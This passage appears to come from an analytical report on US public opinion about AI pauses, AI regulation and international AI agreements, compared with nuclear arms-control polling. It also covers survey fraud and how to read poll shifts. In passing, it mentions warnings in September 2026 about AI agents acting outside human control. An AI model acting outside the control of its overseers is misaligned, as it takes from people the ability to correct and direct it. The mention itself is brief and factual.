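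Fraud can also be organised. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New Hampshire charged eight people with selling about $10 million of fabricated survey data. Language models make this cheaper. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that answered surveys as an invented person. He reported in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) that it passed 99.8 percent of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election.

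Westwood tested what a program could do but did not measure how many programs are already answering polls. His numbers were small partly because that election was close. To erase a lead of 56 percent to 37 in a poll of 1,000 people, someone would have to add 190 fake opponents. A few dozen fake answers are therefore unlikely to erase a large majority for arms control, but a panel in which a fifth of the members are fake could.

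A change in how a poll is run can look like a change in opinion. Suppose real support for the Bergen Treaty is 45 percent, but a tenth of the panel carelessly click "support" every time. The poll will show 50.5 percent. If the polling company improves its checks and removes all the careless respondents before the next poll, support will appear to fall by more than 5 points, although nobody has changed their mind. Switching from telephone to online interviews can have a similar effect, partly because the screen shows a "not sure" option that an interviewer might never have read out.

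### How to judge a reported shift

In September 2015 the *Washington Free Beacon* (2015) reported that public support for the Iran deal was still falling, citing a drop from 56 to 51 percent in polls by ABC and the *Washington Post*. Six checks are enough to judge a claim like this.

1. Find the exact wording of both questions. ABC and the *Post* did repeat their July question, though only to half of the September sample. Their March question, which found 59 percent in favour, had different wording and does not belong in the series.
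2. Check that the same population answered. Both polls covered all adults. If one had covered only voters, or only people who had heard of the deal, the figures would need converting or could not be compared.
3. Compare the change with its sampling error. Square the two margins, add them and take the square root. For samples of 1,000 and 500 the margins are about 3.1 and 4.4 points, so the difference has a margin of about 5.4. A fall of 5 points could be chance.
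4. See where the lost support went. The share with no opinion barely changed, from 7 to 8 percent, while opposition rose by 4 points. That would suggest some growth in opposition if the change were real.
5. Look up who paid and how the pollster found its respondents. Two news organisations paid for this one, and neither was campaigning on the deal.
6. List the events between the two readings, and check whether other pollsters who repeated a question found the same movement. Congress had debated the deal for seven weeks, which could easily have cost it support. But CNN found slightly more support in September than in July, and Quinnipiac found little change during August.

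The newspaper's claim passes the checks on wording, population and sponsor, but the change it reports is too small to tell whether support fell by a few points or stayed the same.

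## What polls say about AI pauses and agreements

In American polls from 2026, support for halting the development of more powerful AI ranges from 21 to 68 percent. The gap is wider than in polls on the Iran deal, but much of it likewise comes from pollsters offering people different choices. The polls agree more closely that people are mostly worried about AI in general.

### From general worry to specific measures

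Pollsters asked about AI often in autumn 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, leaders of the companies developing the most advanced systems were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump opposed one because he feared China would gain an advantage. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In mid-October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos found that 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both results can be true because people can be concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely.

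The table adds results from several other polls. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, covers a Fox News poll. Blue Rose Research (2026) used online panels. Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reposted the results of a poll that Politico commissioned from the firm Public First. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety measures. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) concerns an AI pause bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable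 than people.

Phrases in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73 concerned, 25 not |
| ABC/*Post*/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57 bad, 42 good |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development in the US | 64 too fast, 8 too slow |
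| Blue Rose Research, March | 6,594 people | Pace at which AI is advancing | 57 too fast, 26 right, 2 too slow |
| Public First for Politico, April | Americans | Pace of AI development | 44 too quick |
| Fox News, May | Registered voters | How urgent is federal action on AI regulation? | 77 extremely or very |
| ABC/*Post*/Ipsos, 9–13 October | Adults | Federal regulation of AI | About 67 not enough, 22 about right |
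| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Adults | Require independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86 for, 9 against |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82 agree, 8 disagree |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Adults | Four options for AI companies in the US | 30 stop until safety "can be evaluated", 47 slow down |
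| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | Likely voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63 ban, 17 no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | Likely voters | Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21 ban, 66 standards |
| Poll reported by Common Dreams, September | Voters | The Sanders-Casar bill | 68 for |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | Likely voters | Coordinate with allies on AI standards | 55 for, 26 against |

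Blue Rose and AP-NORC got similar results on the pace of AI once Blue Rose's unsure respondents are excluded. Blue Rose let people say they were not sure, and 15 percent did. Of those who gave another answer, 67 percent said AI was moving too fast, compared with about 65 percent in AP-NORC's poll. Politico's figure was lower, at 44 percent, and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll that was also lower, with half of voters saying AI was moving too fast.

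People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law to stop it. In the Blue Rose survey, 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future and 41 percent were pessimistic. In the ABC poll, 50 percent said AI was good for them personally, although most thought it was bad for society.

How far the parties differ depends on the question. Labow reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats and Republicans differed by 16 points on whether AI carried a high risk of extinction. But AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties called keeping AI under human control a high priority. The AI Policy Institute found that 86 percent of all voters wanted the most powerful systems to have a guaranteed off switch, with a gap of only 5 points between the parties. Hardly anyone has a reason to oppose an off switch in principle, so neither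 party gives anything up by supporting one.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) also reports broad agreement between the parties on AI's risks. But the University of Maryland researchers chose which policies to ask about because earlier surveys had found bipartisan support for them. Their result confirms that some AI policies appeal to both parties, but it can't show how common such policies are.

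### Why support for a pause runs from a fifth to two-thirds

The number of options a poll offers affects its results most. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30 percent of respondents said development of powerful AI systems should stop until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47 percent said it should slow down, and 23 percent chose something else or didn't answer.

If Quinnipiac had offered only a halt or no halt, the 47 percent who wanted a slowdown would have had to choose between them. Support for a halt would have been about 54 percent if half of them had chosen it, and about 65 percent if three-quarters had. Depending on how they split, the result could have been anywhere from 30 to 77 percent, even though no one's views on AI had changed.

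CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, while very few wanted to stop it. The halt Quinnipiac asked about may have drawn more support because it would last only until experts had evaluated a system, which makes it sound like a precaution rather than a permanent stop.

Attaching a condition to a pause can make it more attractive but leave its length unclear. A pause for an evaluation might last months, while the temporary ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll would last until research proved the new systems safe, which could take decades or never happen. Respondents had to guess the length, so those who said yes could have imagined anything from six months to thirty years.

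The most popular condition, which 82 percent agreed with, was that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. Taken literally, that is a pause on one kind of AI. Yet 66 percent preferred standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48 percent took both positions. They may have thought that smarter-than-human AI was distant but that a ban on the next generation of systems would affect them soon. The agree-or-disagree format probably also inflated the 82 percent figure.

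The 68 percent support for the Sanders-Casar bill is the only result here about an actual legislative text, so it is the closest equivalent to support for a treaty. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the bill combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, and people who cared about only one of them had a reason to say yes. The result also depends heavily on how the pollster described the bill and whether the question named Sanders, a left-wing senator whom many Republicans distrust. Comparing the figure with Quinnipiac's 30 percent would require knowing both details.

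Mentioning China probably lowers support for a halt. CBS found that Americans wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, although they also wanted to slow it down. These views are compatible if China slows down too, but a question about American companies alone doesn't include that possibility. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly fewer than half called competition with China extremely or very important, compared with about eight in ten for human control. These surveys didn't ask the same pause question with and without China, so they don't measure the effect of mentioning it.

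### The AI Policy Institute's rewording test

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute tested whether support for regulating AI holds up when the question changes. It surveyed volunteers from online panels, and most of its questions made them choose between two policies, each paired with its strongest objection.

Respondents preferred the temporary ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66 to 21. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 percent chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. The institute interprets the 63 percent as more a rejection of having no rules than a call for prohibition, and its figures support that interpretation.

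The results also suggest that if all three options were offered, support for the ban would be between about 21 and 34 percent. People who preferred standards to a ban would not choose the ban, and the upper figure includes all of the 13 percent who were unsure. Quinnipiac's 30 percent is within that range, although it offered different options and interviewed adults, not likely voters.

The institute found a similar pattern with data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. When the choice was between a ban on local data centres and local data centres without AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose the unregulated centres. Another question kept the wording of the ban but offered data centres with AI safety rules and help for displaced workers as the alternative. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose the regulated centres.

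There is weaker evidence that support for oversight in general holds up when the question is reworded. The institute asked about it in eight ways and found between 59 and 78 percent in favour. The lowest figure was 72 percent when people who were unsure were excluded, so the majority is solid. But the eight questions covered different policies, including formal review before release, testing for national security, and whether government or companies should lead on standards. The 19-point range therefore reflects differences in both policy and wording. A stricter test would vary only the wording of a single policy.

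One of the choices was also uneven. The standards option was described as stopping people from using AI to make bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while the no-regulation option left users responsible for anything illegal. Few people would find the second as attractive, which may explain part of the 78–8 result, the largest lead of the eight.

In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), the AI Policy Institute says its work is to educate policymakers and the public, so it has an interest in showing demand for AI rules. It had less to gain from publishing 21 percent support for a ban, which campaigners for a pause would not welcome. But an organisation that favours standards might not mind this result, since an unpopular ban makes standards look moderate.

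### What has changed since 2023

The idea of an AI pause became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. That August, 72 percent of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute preferred slowing down AI development, according to the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours regulation. The memo also cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66 percent of Americans agreed that AI development needed to slow down. A large majority already favoured slowing down in 2023, and the drop from 72 to 66 percent is not evidence that support has since fallen, because YouGov asked voters what they preferred, while Ipsos asked Americans whether they agreed with a statement.

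Combining other polls can produce the opposite error. The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast was 57 percent in a Blue Rose poll in March, 44 percent in a Politico poll in April, and 64 percent in an AP-NORC poll in September. A reporter who compared only the last two could wrongly conclude that the share had jumped by 20 points in five months.

Repeated questions show a more modest rise in concern, most of it before the summer of 2026:

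| Repeated question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News) | 56%, late 2023 | 63%, December 2025 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | 54%, April 2025 | 64%, March 2026 |

Fox News reported its figure as a 7-point rise over two years, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) gives the other two comparisons. The 10-point change on education is clearly larger than sampling error in polls of normal size, but the 5-point change on regulation is close to the smallest that two such polls can detect. Some of the increase on regulation probably came from people who previously had no answer, since the undecided share fell by 3 points and the share who thought the government was doing enough fell by 2.

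In September 2026, after widely reported warnings about AI agents acting outside human control, 53 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac described this as little changed since March. The warnings may have changed what people feared without changing how many expected harm, or people may already have taken such risks into account. Neither Quinnipiac nor Fox repeated a question about a pause, so their repeated questions measure worry and demand for regulation. Support for a pause may have changed differently.

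### Agreements with other countries

Most AI polls are about what the American government or companies should do. Quinnipiac's question about stopping or slowing AI, for example, specified AI companies in the United States, so the 30 percent result measures support for a halt that might bind only one side. Polls on nuclear weapons were more often about mutual limits, which were far more popular than one-sided ones.

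In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55 percent supported coordinating with allies on AI standards, the only international proposal in the table. Of the 15 measures the institute broke down by party, it was the least popular among both Democrats (55 percent in favour) and Republicans (49 percent). Independents must have been more favourable than either party for overall support to reach 55 percent. Twenty-six percent opposed the proposal, more than opposed any of the eight forms of domestic oversight.

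People may care less about standards abroad, or expect coordination to be slow. Either way, this is weak evidence about an arms-control agreement on AI, because allies are not the countries Americans fear most. Among the same voters, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported controls on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries. Many Americans evidently want to hold rivals back, whereas a treaty with China would limit both countries. Someone who favours export controls could still support such a treaty, just as Americans in 1968 wanted both stronger missile defences and an arms-control settlement with the Russians.

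The treaty against autonomous weapons in the University of Maryland's briefing survey was more popular, at 74 percent, but it covered one military use of AI. A country could give up weapons that choose their own targets and keep developing more advanced AI as fast as before, so the treaty is a much smaller sacrifice than an AI pause.

The respondents in all of these surveys were Americans, so the results don't measure opinion in China or Europe, where an agreement would also need support or at least acceptance.

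### Whether AI decides votes

AI ranked low when pollsters asked people to name the country's most important problem before the November 2026 midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that AP-NORC found the economy and living costs well ahead of it. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that 3 percent chose AI data centres as the most important issue in an NBC News poll that October. About the same share put a SALT agreement first among Congress's priorities in May 1979.

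In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 people who voted in the midterms, about four in ten named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). Only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, although about six in ten thought it would do more to hurt society than help it, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). About half called high prices crucial, and slightly more than half said the same of government corruption.

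Even the quarter who called AI crucial were not necessarily voting for restrictions, since some may have wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and others may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills. Public Citizen cites a poll in which 76 percent preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. Like the candidate questions about arms control, the poll question mentioned only one issue, so it is weak evidence of how much AI regulation matters to voters compared with other issues.

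Data centres seem to have mattered more than AI in general. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. This is compatible with NBC's 3 percent, because a voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important.

Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures, most of which proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning for data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) says that 40 passed, while Reason says the side opposed to data centres won all but two. By either count, the result was far more one-sided than most of the 1982 votes on a nuclear freeze. These measures could also stop construction, unlike the freeze measures, which had no power to stop weapons from being built.

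They were not votes on an AI pause, however. In August 2026 the survey researchers who wrote the Talking Points Memo article asked 1,000 adults about data centres in their communities, and 65 percent were opposed. When asked why in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry. Most of the opposition would therefore apply to any building that used as much water and power, and it might fade if companies built data centres elsewhere.

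The evidence on whether the issue changed any election results is mixed. Opponents of data centres planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 percent to 25, and the association remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic traits. But people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he promoted them. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that the issue no longer distinguished them from their opponents, because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too. But before the election, campaign operatives from both parties had told the *New York Post* that the message was doing poorly with voters.

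## How well support for an AI agreement would hold

Most AI polls have asked about ideas that nobody had yet written into a treaty or campaigned against. Public support for nuclear treaties faced harder tests once opponents made their case, the terms became public and leaders took sides. There is some evidence of how opinion on AI would respond to the same pressures, and the most direct evidence is about a ban on one kind of weapon.

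### Arguments about a weapons treaty

Lethal autonomous weapons use AI to fire on targets without human control. In the summer of 2025 the University of Maryland ran a briefing survey that asked whether the United States should work for an international treaty to ban them, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce the ban. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the results with those of a survey from March 2024.

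| Proposal | In favour, 2024 (%) | In favour, 2025 (%) | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before AI makes important decisions about people | 81 | 79 | 84 | 81 |
| Government audits of such systems | 77 | 78 | 82 | 78 |
| Companies disclose how they trained them | 72 | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84 | 80 | 83 | 78 |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83 | 80 | 83 | 81 |
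| Treaty against lethal autonomous weapons | 81 | 74 | 75 | 77 |

Support for the treaty fell by 7 points, while support for the five domestic rules changed by at most 4 points. If the two samples were of similar size, chance could explain a change of about 4 points, so the treaty is the only proposal that clearly lost support. The survey can't show why, but news from Ukraine, where drones were becoming more autonomous and more useful, may have made the disadvantages of a ban seem greater.

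Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing. These included the arguments that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that limiting the United States and its allies would give an advantage to enemies who used the weapons anyway. More respondents, between 74 and 81 percent, found the arguments in favour convincing, including the argument that the risk of losing control of the weapons was too high. At least a third of respondents must have found an opposing argument convincing and still favoured the treaty.

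In Roper's 1983 poll on the nuclear freeze, the arguments against a freeze had convinced more people than the arguments for one. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons therefore seem to have better arguments than freeze campaigners had, although the surveys differed too much for an exact comparison. Because the Maryland survey didn't record people's opinions before presenting the arguments, its result doesn't show how many people changed their minds because of the warning about enemies.

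The 74 percent also measures general support, since the question was about working towards a treaty and no text existed. More than 100 countries support a ban, according to the Program for Public Consultation, but the United States, Russia, Britain, India, South Korea and Israel do not. Respondents who pictured a ban covering every major military power were supporting something those governments had not agreed to.

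An older study suggests that the military argument can increase support for autonomous weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz objected that earlier polls had asked Americans about these weapons without any context. In his survey experiments, people were more supportive of developing the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and of using them if that would protect American troops.

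Newer data from nine countries fit this pattern. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey that asked 9,000 people about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but people did not reject military AI outright. Those who saw more benefits in AI generally were more supportive of its military use. Those who saw more risks were also more supportive, which was unexpected. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people treat military AI as a strategic necessity because it is dangerous.

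The same reasoning could apply to an AI pause. A person who fears advanced AI may want it stopped everywhere, or may want their own country to build it before a rival does. Widespread worry in polls therefore doesn't guarantee support for a pause.

### Falling behind China

In the debate over pausing AI, the rival country is usually China. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analysed a survey of 2,000 American adults by the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more, and 72 percent did the same for American leadership in AI. At least half of respondents therefore rated both at 6 or more.

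Respondents were then asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues count this answer as no opinion, though some who gave it may have distrusted every institution on the list. Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a partnership either between countries or between government and business.

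People who were more concerned about Chinese leadership were more likely to prefer American control. If two people are alike in age, income, sex and their other views on AI, but one scores 5 points higher on this concern, the study's estimates put that person's odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership at about 2.5 times the other's (e^(5 × (0.135 + 0.046))). The ratio is rough because the 0.046 could be due to chance. People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

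Many Americans are concerned about both China and AI safety, so a campaign could change which concern weighs more without changing any beliefs. Opponents of an agreement would talk about China, and supporters would talk about safety. But these findings are correlations, so measuring the effect of the argument about China would require an experiment that presents it to people. The survey question was also about who should run advanced AI, not who should enforce limits on it.

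### What the public would learn from a draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete agreement of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. No government has proposed their text, but it suggests what a strict AI agreement would contain. The table lists objections that opponents could plausibly make.

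| Subject | What the draft requires | A likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | No training of new AI models with more than 10²⁴ calculations. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training above 10²². | China could veto an American company's work. |
| Chips | Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must keep the chips in a declared facility, open to inspection. | Foreign inspectors could learn commercial or military secrets. |
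| Research | Limits or bans on research into better general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips. Nobody may publish or teach banned work. | Governments would be censoring science. |
| Enforcement | Sanctions against anyone who tries to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. | The agreement could start a war. |
| Exit | A year's notice. A country that leaves must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. | In practice, nobody could leave. |
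| Duration | No end date. The halt could last for decades. | A generation would go without better AI. |

Other details would reassure people. Existing AI services could continue, and the draft allows exceptions for self-driving cars and medical technology. Few individuals own 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because that many chips would take about two years to reach the limit on training.

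The draft binds both leading powers, the term that mattered most in the freeze polls. Its weaker point is that it would give up America's technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Support for the nuclear freeze more than halved when the question described a freeze that gave the Soviet Union an advantage. Those polls don't show how people would react to giving up a lead, which is a smaller sacrifice than falling behind. But an opponent could quote the draft's own supporters acknowledging that it gives up the lead, which SALT II's critics could not do.

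Verification could raise or lower support. Strict inspection addresses the fear that China will cheat, but it also puts Chinese officials inside American data centres. Unlike the six nuclear treaties, the agreement would authorise military strikes on countries that did not join. Scher and colleagues included this provision because they believe superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and they think an explicit threat deters better than an implied one.

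Most people would never hear about most of these terms, as happened with SALT II. Support would depend on which terms politicians repeated. A Chinese inspector who can stop an American company's work is much easier to describe than a limit of 10²⁴ calculations.

Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route in which the two countries would start with declarations and hotlines, then exchange information about data centres, and only later accept limits. This would give the public several smaller steps to judge, but opponents could still attack the early ones as a commitment to the final one.

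### How long a pause would last

Poll questions about an AI pause have usually left its length unclear, but negotiators would have to decide it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed agreements on weapons and the environment, including START and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None of them set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most covered only a country's early withdrawal.

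Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when AI development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that was about the fastest anyone had built a major AI data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice and much harsher conditions for leaving.

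A fixed period would probably be easier to defend in public than a halt with no end date, because supporters could say exactly what they were asking for. But as Finke points out, companies could spend that period preparing to race as soon as it ended. Allowing countries to withdraw at short notice reassures people who worry about being trapped, but gives them less reason to believe that China will stay.

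### What experiments on design have tested

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of proposed AI rules. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

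Safety had the largest effect. Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This understates the preference, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the other 57 percent, the gap was about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57), so people chose safety by roughly 61 percent to 39. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large.

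Respondents in the United States and China, the two countries that any serious agreement would need, were the least interested in international rules. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. In China, even the preference for safety was small enough to be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers have more to lose from sharing control. Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to contradict their government. International rules were more popular for AI in warfare than for AI at work or in policing, so the public might support an agreement about military AI more readily than one about AI in general.

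None of the proposals involved a tradeoff, so respondents could choose safety without accepting slower medical research or a fall in the value of their pensions. The experiment also left out inspection by a rival, enforcement by force, how long an agreement would last and how a country could leave it, as did Sargent and colleagues' survey. Neither study can show whether people would still support an agreement that included the terms most likely to cause an argument.

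### Who would give the cues

In autumn 2026 President Trump opposed the slowdown that the leaders of the main AI companies wanted. In the nuclear debates, missile manufacturers did not ask the government to limit missiles. A company that asks for limits on its own business appears to be speaking against its interests, which makes its warning more believable. Critics can reply that established companies want rules that keep out competitors.

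The companies' position could also change once an agreement was drafted. Calling for a slowdown is a much smaller commitment than accepting a halt of several decades. Some senators who wanted arms control withheld support from SALT II because they thought it was too weak, and company leaders could reject an AI agreement because they thought it was too strict.

The parties had not settled into opposing positions on AI. The Sanders-Casar bill came from the left, but Republican candidates had also turned against data centres. Among voters, the gap between the parties was 2 points on the autonomous-weapons treaty in 2025. In 2026 it was 5 points on a guaranteed off switch and 22 on whether AI was developing too fast. All three gaps were smaller than the 35-point gap on New START. Each was measured only once, so the figures don't show whether the parties are moving apart.

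By the summer of 2025, Republican voters had not obviously followed the White House on AI regulation. Its AI Action Plan, published shortly before the Maryland survey, opposed regulation on the ground that it would hold back American dominance. Republicans in the survey were nevertheless slightly more favourable than Democrats to all five domestic rules. This is weak evidence that they would resist a cue from Trump, because many of them had probably not heard of the plan. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology did not affect which designs people preferred, but their proposals carried no party labels, and people may react differently to a rule with a politician's name on it.

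If Guisinger and Saunders's findings apply to AI, nonpartisan scientists have more influence on public opinion now than they would after a long fight in Congress.

If Trump changed his mind, he could also do more for an agreement than most presidents. He is known for wanting to beat China, so his signature could reassure doubters, as a hawk's does in Kreps and colleagues' model, and Republican voters could support the agreement without opposing their party. A Democratic president who signed the same agreement might have to offer sceptical senators much more, perhaps extra spending on military AI that it did not cover.

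### The case that support would last

Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, argues that Americans are wary of government regulation but clearly more wary of AI without constraints. His survey supports him in one important respect, since majorities in both parties favoured each proposal even after respondents heard strong objections to it. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise expect rules that prioritise safety, put governments in charge and have countries cooperate to last longer politically than rules designed for rapid innovation.

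They also found that the preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky and expected it to affect them personally. They expect opinion to change as people experience the technology. If AI turns out to be more useful and less frightening than people expected, support for limits could fall without any campaign against those limits.

Distrust of AI companies is another possible source of lasting support, but the evidence for it is mixed. Americans in the experiment preferred rules made by governments to rules made by technology firms. Across the seven countries, though, people who trusted technology firms were about as likely to support regulation as people who did not. Support might therefore change little if companies regained the public's trust or lost more of it in a scandal.

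Accidents and other visible incidents could matter more. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where opinion has been very sensitive to such events. Yet the warnings about AI agents in September 2026 barely changed the share of people who told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A single much worse event might have a different effect. It could also strengthen the argument for building powerful AI first, if people blamed China for it.

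### The case that support would fall

Sargent and colleagues found firm support for oversight but much less certainty about who should provide it. They argue that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans accept supervision by institutions outside their country. Jungherr and colleagues describe opinion on military AI as "conditionally permissive". This is also a reason for caution, because people who accept AI weapons under some conditions could come to accept exceptions to an agreement.

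The AI Policy Institute's rewording test gives a more direct reason for doubt, because support for a ban was two-thirds lower when the alternative was mandatory standards rather than no regulation. Opponents of a pause could therefore propose standards instead of defending unregulated AI, and that would be enough to win over many people who now tell pollsters they want a halt. President Reagan tried something similar when he endorsed an alternative to the immediate nuclear freeze.

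Supporters of an agreement have also not yet faced a campaign like the one against SALT II. No text has been negotiated, so opponents have had no specific terms to attack, and nobody has experienced the drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposal does not exist. They believe it would develop if the public and world leaders understood the danger, but they offer no evidence from polls or experiments. In the 1950s, learning about fallout did not turn most Americans against nuclear tests.

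Several nuclear treaties kept majority support even though few people knew their details, so low knowledge alone is not a good reason to expect support for an AI agreement to collapse. People might also find it hard to notice what they lose during a pause in AI development, because they seldom miss products that nobody has made.

Scher and colleagues add that people who don't fear extinction could support a halt for other reasons, such as unemployment, military instability or misuse of AI. This range of reasons makes a majority easier to build but harder to keep. After two years, retraining or welfare payments might satisfy someone worried about jobs, while someone worried about extinction would want the halt to continue until researchers had solved the safety problem.

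### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Unlike nuclear missiles, AI is something many people use themselves. Half of Americans say it is good for them personally, so they can judge limits on it by their own experience as well as by what politicians tell them. Jungherr and colleagues found that general beliefs about AI's benefits predicted support for military AI better than attitudes to military force did. As AI becomes more useful at work and at home, people may grow less willing to restrict it, even for purposes that have little to do with their own.

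Arms manufacturers also made money from the weapons that treaties limited, but their main customer was the government. AI companies sell directly to the public and to other businesses, so a halt would affect many more investors and employees. Scher and colleagues expect costs to industry and financial markets. If share prices fell during the negotiations, opponents would have an argument that people could understand without knowing the agreement's terms.

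Verification is also less developed for AI than it was for missiles in 1979, when satellites could count launchers. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult. Chips that reliably report how they are being used may be two to five years away. Research is even harder to check, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method in secret.

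The limit would also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. If research continued at that rate, a model trained at the limit of 10²⁴ calculations three years into the agreement could match one that needed 27 times as many at the start. The organisation running the agreement would have to keep lowering the limit or suppress the research. Supporters of an AI agreement would have to defend terms that kept changing, whereas New START's cap on warheads meant much the same when it expired as when it began.

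The danger from superintelligence is also less familiar than the danger from nuclear weapons was. By the time of the first nuclear treaties, people had seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and if an agreement prevented it, opponents could say that the danger had never been real.

### What to expect under different conditions

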